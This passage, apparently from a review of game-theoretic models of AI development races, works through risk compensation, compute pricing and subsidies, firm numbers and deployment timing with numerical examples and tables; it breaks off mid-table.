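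A safety improvement may also help researchers develop more capable technology, which would move the boundary out and bring back some compensation. The model ignores this possibility. In the example with e = 0.5, halving κ from 0.25% to 0.125% lowers the danger from 10% to 5% if the boundary stays at 40 points, but only to 7.5% if the same improvement moves the boundary to 60 points.

### Which systems the breakthrough makes safer

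A breakthrough that lowers κ improves safety most in the most capable systems. According to the announcement, research does reduce risk in some cases, including when safety insights do not scale with performance.

Suppose two developers with e = 0.5 and κ = 1% each have a system with 20 points of performance and a 20% risk. One possible breakthrough halves κ. Another removes the risk from the first 10 points of performance and leaves κ at 1% for every point after that. Either would cut the risk of the existing systems to 10%, so a test on those systems could not distinguish the two breakthroughs. But the developers respond to the first by moving to 40 points, which returns the risk to 20%, and to the second by moving only to 22 points, which brings the risk to 12%.

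The same distinction explains why a lower tax helps in the 2013 model. With p = c − τs, the frontier is s = (c − p)/τ. Lowering τ raises the performance of a fully safe system, c − τ, while a reckless one stays at c. Each point of performance that a team gives up then adds more safety, so the team has more reason to be cautious. When κ falls, each point given up adds less. Both changes make safety easier to achieve, but lowering τ weakens the incentive to take risks, while lowering κ strengthens it.

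The effect also depends on who receives the breakthrough. If only one of the two developers in the example halves its κ from 1% to 0.5%, it takes the lead and the danger falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Once its rival gets the breakthrough too, the danger returns to 20%. The drop to 19% fits another of the announcement's cases, in which improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk. Helping the laggard can also reduce risk when the leader is at the boundary. For example, if the leader is at 40 points with κ = 0.25% and the laggard has κ = 1%, the danger is 14%. Giving the laggard the leader's safety methods lowers it to 10%.

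### When the danger rises

Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can even raise the total risk in the model. This happens only if the improvement scales to all levels of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. The announcement calls both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely to apply in practice.

In the worked example, replacing the ratio formula with a logistic contest is enough to produce the result. Under the ratio formula, going from 10 points to 11 against an equal rival raises the chance of winning to 52.4%, but going from 40 to 41 raises it only to 50.6%. Extra performance therefore becomes less useful as both developers acquire more of it. Under the logistic formula only the gap counts, so a point is worth as much at 40 as at 10. The equilibrium is then

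s = 2κ/(me)

and safety falls with κ until the developers reach the boundary. With m = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the danger is 20% at κ = 2%, 40% at κ = 1.5% and 50% at κ = 1.25%, where both developers reach 40 points. From there it falls, but it is below the original 20% only once κ is under 0.5%.

Emery-Xu et al. and Roussel et al. both use logistic contests, so the winning rule is not unusual. The assumption about scaling seems more doubtful. Under the same logistic contest, a breakthrough that removed the risk from only the first 10 points would leave the danger unchanged.

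### A single developer

Risk compensation does not need a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models one lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done an amount A of safety work. The probability of avoiding catastrophe and the lab's expected payoff are

s = exp(−p/A), and s(p + k)

Here p is performance, measured by the benefit it brings the lab, and k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Doubling A lets the lab double its performance at the same risk. Safety work therefore acts like a cut in the price of performance, and the lab buys more of it. The lab's best choice is p = A − k, or no risky deployment at all if A is less than k. Its safety is then

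s = exp(−(1 − k/A))

If k = 0, the danger is 63% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is positive, the danger rises with safety work until performance reaches its upper limit, which is 9 in the table.

| Safety work, A | Performance at k = 1 | Danger at k = 1 | Danger at k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 55% | 63% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 59% |
| 20 | 9 | 36% | 36% |
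| 50 | 9 | 16% | 16% |

The turning point is where A equals the limit plus k, which is 10 here. The post compares this pattern to the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying so much more common that more people died. Later improvements made each flight much safer without making pilots reckless, because reckless flying offers passengers very little.

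As A rises from 1 to 10, the expected payoff of the lab in the table keeps rising, from 1 to 4.1, even though the chance of catastrophe goes from zero to 59%. So whether the safety work did harm depends on how much weight other people, including future generations, would give to survival.

Mistaken beliefs can add to the danger. Suppose A = 2 and k = 1, but the lab thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they actually have. It chooses a performance of 3 instead of 1, which raises the danger from 39% to 78%.

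### States that can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, apply risk compensation to states competing over a military technology. The states learn about the technology over time. At each point, a state can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy the most capable version it can build. Deploying the most capable version gives a state the best chance of winning, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

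A one-round game without the option to wait, like the earlier one between careful and hasty teams, is enough to show the mechanism. Two equal states each choose a modest version with a 2% risk of disaster or a capable version with a risk δ, which always beats the modest one. If both states choose the modest version, each expects 0.98(1 − e/2). A state that switches to the capable version expects 1 − δ. Both can therefore hold back in equilibrium if

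δ ≥ 1 − 0.98(1 − e/2)

This threshold is 12% at e = 0.2, 22% at e = 0.4 and 41% at e = 0.8. Deploying the capable version is also an equilibrium, so the table below assumes that the states hold back whenever they can.

| Risk of the capable version, δ | Danger at e = 0.2 | Danger at e = 0.4 | Danger at e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
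| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Research that cuts δ from 30% to 20% has no effect when enmity (e) is 0.2, makes disaster ten times as likely when e is 0.4, and removes a third of the danger when e is 0.8. Once δ is below the threshold, both states already deploy the capable version, so every further improvement lowers the danger. Higher enmity raises the threshold, so safety research starts to help while the technology is still quite dangerous. Even so, higher enmity does not lower the danger in any row.

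Stafford and colleagues likewise conclude from their full model that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer. Making the modest version safer has no such drawback in the one-round game, because it lowers the risk the states already accept and gives them more reason to keep accepting it.

The full model also includes a laggard that may catch up. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it takes less care over safety for a chance at the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Sharing knowledge with a laggard could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

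### Evidence for compensation

*Notes on risk compensation* recounts the classic evidence, Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in other domains found little or no compensation. The post suggests that some of them may have missed it, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. Evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. A race between AI developers is more like NASCAR than commuting, but the analogy doesn't show how large the effect would be.

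The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a more direct test, at least for small stakes. Participants played unsafely about equally often at maximum risks of 90% and 60%, so the lower maximum cut their danger by about a third. To offset this fully, they would have had to play unsafely one and a half times as often at the lower maximum. But the risk was private, and the players had only a few rounds to adjust.

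### Can safety research do harm?

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) had already warned in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that well-meant alignment work can have adverse effects. They advised governments and other public-interest institutions to specifically support work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, they call risk compensation in AI "the dangerous valley problem".

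The main objection in the comments on that post is that AI companies show little restraint. If they already build the most capable systems they can, they are at the performance boundary, and safety work simply lowers the danger. The post's author largely agreed about the present, but expected restraint to become more common once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The argument that better safety methods can cause harm therefore depends on a forecast that developers will one day hold back, and that these methods will then lead them to stop holding back.

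Restraint might also make other effects of safety research more important. The same commenter argued that, among cautious developers, the greatest danger would come from whichever one most underestimated the risk. Much technical safety work helps developers form a common view of the dangers, which would make such an outlier less likely. For instance, testing a model for dangerous abilities may reveal that it is riskier than its developer believed, which would give the developer a reason to slow down. Developers also need time to offset a safety improvement by building something more capable, so the improvement lowers the danger at least until then.

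The result can change again when developers respond to one another over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, faster outside progress on safety favours pacing over racing, but the equilibrium in which both firms race remains.

Rules could prevent compensation directly. In the straight-line example with e = 0.5, if performance were capped at 20 points, halving κ from 1% to 0.5% would cut the danger from 20% to 10%. *Notes on risk compensation* also suggests combining safety work with a cap on capabilities. A required minimum safety level of s = 0.9 would cut the danger to 10% immediately, but developers would use later breakthroughs to raise performance until they reached that minimum.

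The effect of a safety standard also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both act as a commitment mechanism, and they lead to greater safety and better performance than regulating neither or only one.

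## Safety paid for out of a fixed budget, 2023 to 2026

The safety breakthroughs in the last section come from outside and use none of the developers' resources. Most safety work, however, takes computing power, staff and money that could have made the developer's system faster or more capable. The opportunity cost of this work is the value of what those resources would have produced in their best alternative use.

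### What a unit of safety costs

Computing power is the clearest case, since a developer can move it between uses at short notice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic filing that describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. A pledge of this kind sets no dollar amount, and keeping it means giving up whatever else OpenAI would have done with the chips.

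In the budget formula p = B·Xₚ^β, the performance lost to safety spending depends heavily on the elasticity β, because extra computing power adds less to performance when β is low. Spending 36% of the budget on safety lowers performance by 36% if β = 1, by 20% if β = 0.5 and by 8.5% if β = 0.2.

Each additional unit of safety spending also lowers performance by more than the last. With B = 1, β = 0.5 and a budget of 100, the first unit lowers performance from 10 to 9.95, a loss of 0.5%. After 36 units, the next one lowers the remaining performance by 0.8%, and after 96 units, by 13%. The loss does not grow this way in models that subtract safety from performance.

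A team should move resources to safety until the last unit is worth the same in either use. The inequality in the 2018 blog post on incentive gradients describes this stopping point for any trade-off between safety and the chance of winning. Calculating where the point lies requires a formula for what safety spending produces.

### Computing power at a price

Jensen and colleagues use two formulas, one for performance and one for safety output:

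p = B·Xₚ^β

z = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

As before, z is the odds that a team's system causes no disaster, and a positive θ means that more capable systems are harder to secure. A and B measure how productive the team is at each kind of work, and α is the elasticity of safety with respect to the computing power spent on it.

Because teams buy their computing power at a price r, each team's expected payoff is

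σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

where σ (sigma) is the chance that no team causes a disaster and q is the team's chance of winning. Opportunity cost still governs how a team divides what it buys, because at the best choice the last unit earns exactly r in either use.

Suppose a team multiplies both kinds of spending by c. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which makes safety harder, and the net effect on safety output is

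z → c^(α − θβ)·z

Safety output therefore rises with the size of the whole operation if θ is below α/β, and falls if θ is above it. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling all computing power multiplies safety output by 1.19 if θ = 0.5, and by 0.84 if θ = 1.5. A team that starts with a 90% chance of safety (odds of 9) ends up at 91.5% in the first case and 88.3% in the second.

The same exponent determines how identical rivals respond to the price. Take two of them, each carrying its own independent risk. Setting the value of the last unit equal to r in both uses gives

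r·Xₛ = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + z)

r·Xₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + z)]

The right-hand sides do not contain r, so at any given level of safety, each team spends the same amount of money on each use whatever the price. If the price halves, both teams buy twice as much computing power for both uses, and their safety output changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). They then rebalance their spending, which dampens the change without reversing it, at least for the values used here. More expensive computing power therefore makes identical rivals safer only if θ exceeds α/β. Jensen and colleagues reverse this condition in their introduction, but their formal claim and algebra match the version given here.

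The table gives the disaster probability when α = β = 0.5, d = 0.5, and A is set so that each team is 90% safe at the base price.

| Price of computing power | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the base price | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Base price | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Twice the base price | 21.0% | 19.0% | 17.9% |

Doubling the price roughly halves the computing power the teams buy but changes the danger by only one or two percentage points. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the work, concludes that simply changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. The same condition on θ would apply if a government rationed computing power instead of taxing it, because a smaller budget also scales down both uses.

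Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI is on. If safety research takes a growing share of computing power as systems become more capable, θ is high and expensive chips help. Jensen and colleagues cite one finding that suggests otherwise, which is that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. This is weak evidence about disasters, because getting a chatbot to decline harmful requests is much easier than keeping a system safe when it is more capable than its overseers.

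### Whom to subsidise

A government or a cloud provider could also charge different teams different prices. Jensen and colleagues searched for equilibria by computer, having each team respond repeatedly to the other's last choice until neither changed its own. They then checked each claim over a large set of parameter values, so the results are patterns observed in the model, not proven theorems.

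In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single team makes the chance of disaster as small as one likes, provided the teams lose something in a disaster. The favoured team gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. Smaller subsidies can do harm, because they leave the race competitive while raising the favoured team's performance, which then takes more work to make safe.

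The subsidy may have to be very large to reduce the risk of disaster much. In the example with θ = 1.5, letting one team pay a third of its rival's price raises the probability of disaster from 19.0% to 19.3%. Even when the team pays 1.5% of its rival's price and wins 80% of the time, the probability is still 16%.

With independent risks, the result also seems to need a positive θ. A team with no hope of winning builds a weak system, which is easy to secure when θ is positive. At θ = 0, a weak system is as hard to secure as a strong one, so the losing team will not spend enough to make it perfectly safe. In the example recalculated with θ = 0, even giving one team free computing power lowers the danger only from 19% to 12%. Jensen and colleagues themselves add the caveat that the size of the prize must not depend on performance, because a team that values better performance for its own sake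 would never turn all its attention to safety.

For modest subsidies, the best recipient depends on how the teams differ and on who can cause a disaster.

| How the teams differ | Every team carries its own risk | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from the same computing power | Subsidise the stronger team if θ is high, the weaker one if θ is low | Subsidise the stronger team if θ is above −1 |
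| One believes safety is far harder to achieve | No general rule | Subsidise the team that believes safety is harder |

When θ is low, both teams are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that subsidizing the stronger team leaves the weaker one so far behind that it cuts corners on safety. This matters much more if a losing team can still cause a disaster. When θ is high, both teams are reluctant to pay for safety, and widening the gap at least lets the leader relax. In Jensen and colleagues' illustration, where one team is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price, the safest policy at high θ is no subsidy.

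The second row of the table concerns beliefs about A. Suppose a careful team correctly believes that A is 10, while a careless team believes it is higher and therefore that safety is cheap. If the gap in beliefs is wide enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to help the careful team win. If every team carries its own risk, helping the careful team leaves the careless one just as able to cause a disaster. When the gap is small, it can be safer to subsidise the careless team, even if only the winner can cause a disaster.

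The explanation for that result also applies to teams that differ in how much they fear a disaster. A cautious team that falls behind gives up little safety to catch up, whereas a less cautious team gives up a lot. A subsidy to the cautious team can therefore provoke more risk-taking than a subsidy to its rival. Jensen and colleagues find that, for many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the team that fears disaster less. In their summary, they suggest tying subsidies to behaviour instead, for instance through discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

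### More firms sharing the same resources

Jensen and colleagues mostly hold the number of teams at two and vary the price. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) vary the number of firms. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of what they call doom but delays arrival. They find that fragmentation (more firms sharing the same total resources) raises both the industry's total speed and the probability that AGI, once it arrives, ends in doom.

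A small model shows how this can happen. Its formulas and numbers are an illustration, not those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Each of n firms has resources R and puts a share φ (phi) of them into speed, which gives it a hazard rate of φR per year. If it wins, the probability of disaster is D = φ/2, so a firm that spends everything on speed has an even chance of causing a disaster. The first firm to finish safely gets 1 and the others get 0. A disaster costs every firm d = 0.5, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. With equal firms, the equilibrium share solves

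(1.25n − 0.5)φ² − (n − 1 − 1.5r/R)φ − r/R = 0

The next table shows a fixed pool of resources split among different numbers of firms. The pool would produce a combined hazard rate of 0.4 if all of it went into speed. The last column gives the expected value to each firm of AGI arriving, whichever firm builds it: (1 − D)/n − dD.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Expected years to AGI | Disaster probability | Value of AGI to each firm |
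|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 6.6 | 19% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 57% | 4.4 | 28% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 67% | 3.8 | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 72% | 3.5 | 36% | −0.10 |

With n equal firms, a firm that becomes 1% faster raises its chance of winning by (n − 1)/n² of a percentage point. The danger it adds matters only in the races it wins, which are 1/n of the total. Dividing the gain in its chance of winning by this share gives (n − 1)/n, which is zero for a single firm, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for eight. The incentive to sacrifice safety to beat rivals therefore grows with their number, but each further rival adds less, and most of the increase in danger comes from the first few.

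### Racing for something with negative value

As more firms join the race, the value of AGI to each firm falls because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and the prize comes with more danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size at which this value reaches zero. Above that size, firms still race, although they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

In the illustration, the critical number has a simple formula. When AGI is worth nothing on average, its timing does not matter, and each firm chooses the φ that maximises φ(1 − D) − φdD. That gives D = 1/(2 + 2d), and setting the value of AGI to zero then gives

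n* = 2 + 1/d

The critical number of firms falls as the disaster gets worse, from six at d = 0.25 to four at d = 0.5 and three at d = 1.

With eight firms, each expects a discounted payoff of −0.07 from racing. If nobody built AGI, each would get zero. But a firm that puts everything into safety while the other seven continue expects −0.13, because it gives up its chance at the prize and remains exposed to disasters the others cause. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work: a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. She and Bueno de Mesquita think this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while spending billions on development. Common rules would relieve pressure on a firm, which it cannot do alone.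 The model shows that such behaviour can be consistent, though the same public statements would also fit a firm that simply expects AGI to be profitable.

This trap depends on each firm choosing without being able to react to the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model as a static game, like the 2013 race, with market structure added. In the paper's own model, two firms advance until they decide to stop for good, and the danger grows with the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. If firms find out slowly enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both continue until disaster strikes.

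### When extra resources help

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect of those resources on the probability of doom changes sign at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend on safety as well as speed.

The illustration has the same property. The next table compares two groups of firms. Each firm in the first group could reach a hazard rate of 0.05 by spending everything on speed, and each firm in the second has ten times the resources.

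| Firms | Danger, R = 0.05 | Danger, R = 0.5 | Years to AGI, R = 0.05 | Years to AGI, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 17.7% | 34 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% | 16 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 36.7% | 3.5 | 0.34 |

The reason is impatience. With one or two firms, AGI is worth having, so firms lose by waiting for it, and a poorly funded firm neglects safety to shorten a very long wait. A well-funded firm will finish soon anyway and can be more careful. With eight firms, AGI is a loss on average, so each firm gains a little by delaying it and has a reason to hold back its own speed. When all the firms are rich, the loss comes soon whatever any one of them does, so holding back achieves less and each firm moves resources from safety to speed. With exactly four firms, the timing of AGI doesn't matter, and the firms' resources don't affect how they balance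 safety and speed.

The effect is large for a single firm and small for eight. In the eight-firm race, a regulator who cut every firm's resources by 90% would lower the probability of disaster by less than one percentage point, although the firms would take ten times as long to finish. In a market with one or two firms, the same cut would raise the probability of disaster. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

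The sign change in the illustration has a different source from the one in the model of Jensen and colleagues, where the effect of extra computing power depends on θ and not on the number of teams. Their payoffs are not discounted, so it makes no difference whether AI arrives in one year or thirty, whereas timing matters in the illustration. Danger in the illustration depends only on how a firm splits its resources, so scaling everything up leaves safety unchanged, as it does in their model at θ = α/β. If danger depended instead on the absolute amount spent on safety, extra resources would still lower it at the critical market size. A policymaker who wanted to know whether restricting chips makes AI safer would therefore need to know how fast the difficulty of safety grows with capability and how many serious competitors there are.

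### Promises and public projects

A firm can also change its rivals' behaviour by promising slower, safer development. According to UChicago Harris, competitors slow down too if the promise is credible, and all the firms can end up better off.

In the two-firm row of the fixed-pool table, each firm spends 57% of its resources on speed and expects a payoff of 0.150. If one firm commits to 50%, the other's best response is to drop to 55%. The disaster probability then falls from 28% to 26%, and the committed firm's payoff rises to 0.152, while its rival's rises much more, to 0.168. A voluntary commitment can therefore benefit the firm that makes it here, but only if the commitment is small. Committing to 40% would lower the firm's payoff to 0.145.

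Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris attributes this to a safer path to AGI and a calming effect on private firms. The illustration supports only the first reason. If a public developer with the same resources joins the two firms and spends 20% on speed, it wins about 15% of the time, and the disaster probability again falls to 26%. But the private firms raise their shares for speed slightly, from 57% to 58%, because the project is still a rival. The calming effect therefore depends on details of the model.

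### When caution uses no resources

More firms do not mean more danger in every model, either. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which neither tightening nor loosening restrictions uses any resources. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example by limiting what an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them beyond some unknown level triggers a catastrophe for everyone.

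In this model the danger depends only on the least restrained player. Anyone more cautious than that player gives up power without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same restrictions. The player who most values winning determines how strict those restrictions can be. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

Starting from a common level of restrictions, a player gains by loosening its own if a 1% increase in power lowers the chance of survival by less than

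m(n − 1) / (n(1 + nd)) percent

where d is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. With m = 1 and d = 2, this is 0.10% for two players and 0.07% for five, so the larger group is more careful. An extra bit of power is less likely to decide a contest among five, while the added danger threatens the player whether it wins or loses. In the fixed-budget illustration, by contrast, a firm's own recklessness hurts it only when it wins, and that happens less often as rivals join.

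Polborn describes a contest between two players as the worst case. This follows from the formula only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the value of winning. At d = 0.5, the risk is highest with three players, at 0.27%, compared with 0.25% for two and 0.23% for five.

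## Waiting before deployment, 2025 to 2026

A developer can also make its system safer by testing it for longer before deployment, but a rival may then deploy first. The model of Stafford and colleagues already let states wait, and two papers from 2026 make the date of deployment the main decision. One concludes that rivals deploy far too early. The other finds that they may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rival's experience.

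### How waiting makes a system safer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, models two developers whose safety depends only on how long they have waited. After t years the safety level is

s = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here λ is the safety learning rate. It works like a hazard rate, as if researchers had a chance λ per year of solving the safety problem. Turning the formula round gives the delay needed for any level of safety:

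t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / λ

At λ = 0.2 per year, the danger halves every 3.5 years, so 90% safety takes 11.5 years and 99% takes 23. At λ = 1, the same levels take 2.3 and 4.6 years. Each additional point of safety takes longer than the last, and full safety is never reached, whereas in the simple delay formula T = T₀ + τs every point takes equally long. Tan treats λ as fixed and equal for both developers, and leaves the choice of how much to spend on safety research to companion work.

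### Deploying at an expected loss

The first developer to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. If the system is safe, it is worth V, of which the follower gets a share f. If it is unsafe, both developers lose d. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)d − I

follower: fsV − (1 − s)d

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − s)d, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better if

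V > I / ((1 − 2f)s)

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. It does not depend on d, so a worse disaster gives neither developer a reason to let the other go first. Deploying has a positive expected value, however, only above a second threshold that does depend on d:

V > (I + (1 − s)d) / ((1 − f)s)

When V lies between the two thresholds, a developer expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by following. Tan calls this the suicide region. It exists whenever

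(1 − 2f)(1 − s)d > fI

If the winner takes everything (f = 0), this is true for any disaster cost above zero and any safety level below 1. (The condition printed in Tan's paper agrees with the two thresholds only in that case.)

Tan gives no numerical example, but suppose V = 50, I = 10, d = 100, f = 0 and λ = 0.2. After five years, s is 63%, the preemption threshold is 15.8 and deployment breaks even at a prize of 74. The prize of 50 lies between these two values, so it is inside the region. The leader's expected payoff is −15.2 and the follower's is −36.8. Doubling d to 200 leaves the preemption threshold at 15.8 but raises the break-even prize to 132, so the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

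### Why neither developer waits

Comparing leader and follower leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than −15.2. At any single moment in the suicide region, a developer should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to continue, whereas Abraham and colleagues allow both sides to hold back.

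A better reason for pessimism is that each developer can gain by deploying slightly before its rival. Safety keeps improving, so deployment eventually becomes worthwhile and somebody will do it. If both developers plan to deploy after 9.2 years, when the safety level s is 84%, the leader expects 16 and the follower −16. A developer that deployed a week early would be sure of leading, at almost no extra risk. Its rival can foresee this and plan to deploy a week before that. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date back to 1.1 years, when s is only 20%. At that point leading is no better than following, and both developers expect −80.

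The developers wait even that long only because deployment is costly. If it cost nothing (I = 0), they would deploy immediately and disaster would be certain, as it is for two equal teams in the 2013 model. Both results depend on a tiny lead winning the whole prize. If a developer a week behind still had nearly an even chance of winning the prize, its expected share f would be close to one half, and neither developer would gain much by hurrying.

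A developer with no rival behaves very differently. If it discounts the future at a rate r, it does best to wait until the danger has fallen to

1 − s = r(V − I) / ((r + λ)(V + d))

At r = 0.05, it waits 14.7 years and accepts a danger of 5.3%. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment gains by learning more first, and economists call this gain the option value of waiting. Competition can destroy nearly all of it.

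The next table shows how the dates depend on the safety learning rate. Tan's social planner deploys once the sum of both developers' payoffs is positive, and that sum counts d twice.

| Learning rate λ | Rivals deploy after | Deployment breaks even for the leader after | Planner's threshold reached after | Lone developer deploys after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 13.2 years | 18.3 years | 24.2 years |
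| 0.2 | 1.1 years | 6.6 years | 9.2 years | 14.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |

Faster learning shortens every delay but does not make the race safer. The rivals deploy at s = 20% whatever the value of λ, because leading becomes worthwhile when sV reaches I. Better safety research therefore only makes them launch earlier. The lone developer launches both earlier and more safely, and its danger falls from 8.9% in the first row to 1.3% in the last.

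The planner's threshold is a low standard because it marks the earliest date at which deploying is better than never deploying, with a danger of 16%. A planner who could pick the best date, again with r = 0.05, would wait about 17 years at λ = 0.2 and accept a danger of 3%.

### Changing the payoffs

Because the shared loss cancels, Tan looks for remedies that affect the leader and follower differently. One is to give the loser part of the prize, as a treaty version of the windfall clause might. In the example with λ = 0.2, a share of 30% delays the race from 1.1 to 3.5 years and cuts the danger from 80% to 50%. A share of 38% delays it to the planner's threshold of 9.2 years.

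Another remedy is a liability that only the leader pays. Tan finds that it must equal 2d, twice the cost of global ruin, to delay deployment to the planner's threshold, and admits that nobody could post that much collateral. A smaller liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 50 delays deployment to 4.6 years.

The figure of 2d may also be too pessimistic. In Tan's formula, the developer pays the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposed rule, any developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate would lose its collateral, whether or not the system is safe. In the example, collateral of 32 therefore has the same effect as a liability of 200. Certification is probably the harder problem, because someone has to be able to tell whether s has reached 84%.

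Mistrust leads developers to deploy sooner. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, leading has an extra benefit of d times the perceived difference in safety, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium grows with d, so the developers most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to hurry. In the example, a difference of five percentage points cuts the wait from 1.1 years to about six months.

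Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. That follows if developers conclude from the accident only that a disaster would be worse than they thought. But they could also learn that safety research is going more slowly than they believed. If they lowered their estimate of λ from 0.2 to 0.1, they would wait 2.2 years instead of 1.1, though they would still deploy at what they believed was 20% safety.

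### When firms wait for each other

If the follower's share of the prize is too large, above 40% in the example, each developer would rather follow than lead, and both wait for the other to go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a similar waiting game, but in their model firms wait because they can learn from a rival's release.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability u. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe technology and incurs a liability L from an unsafe one. If both firms are in the market, they split the profits and liabilities. Releasing a product in the first period reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second. A firm that waits runs a private test, which detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never flags a safe one.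 If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a market share k of more than half when its rival enters later.

The technologies may also resemble each other. Their similarity ρ runs from 0, where the safety of one is independent of the safety of the other, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe. Choi and colleagues argue that AI systems are unusually similar because developers build many of them on the same few foundation models, large general-purpose models that others adapt.

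Suppose first that the test is perfect. Let u = 0.56, L = 1 and k = 0.8, and let both periods count equally. Releasing early loses 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 on average in the first period and reveals nothing that the test would not, so the firms would maximise their joint profit by waiting. But a firm that releases alone gains 30 percentage points of market share in the second period if both technologies are safe. The probability of that is

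(1 − u)(1 − u + ρu)

which rises with similarity. A lead over a rival is only worth having if the rival's product works, since a safe firm gets the whole market anyway when its rival fails.

| Similarity ρ | Chance that both are safe | Gain from going first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.058 | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.095 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 1 | 44% | 0.132 | Both release early |

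In the last row, the gain exceeds the loss of 0.12, so each firm releases early whatever its rival does. Each ends up with 0.16, but would have 0.22 if both waited. In the middle row, a firm is better off releasing early only if its rival does too, because they then share the first-period loss and each loses only 0.06. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out.

### When the test is unreliable

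When the test is unreliable, a firm gains useful information from a rival's release. In this example, the test catches 70% of unsafe technologies, u = 0.62, L = 1 and k = 0.6. One firm's payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Identical technologies (ρ = 1) | Unrelated technologies (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release early | Release early | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Release early | Wait | −0.01 | 0.05 |
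| Wait | Release early | 0.15 | 0.15 |
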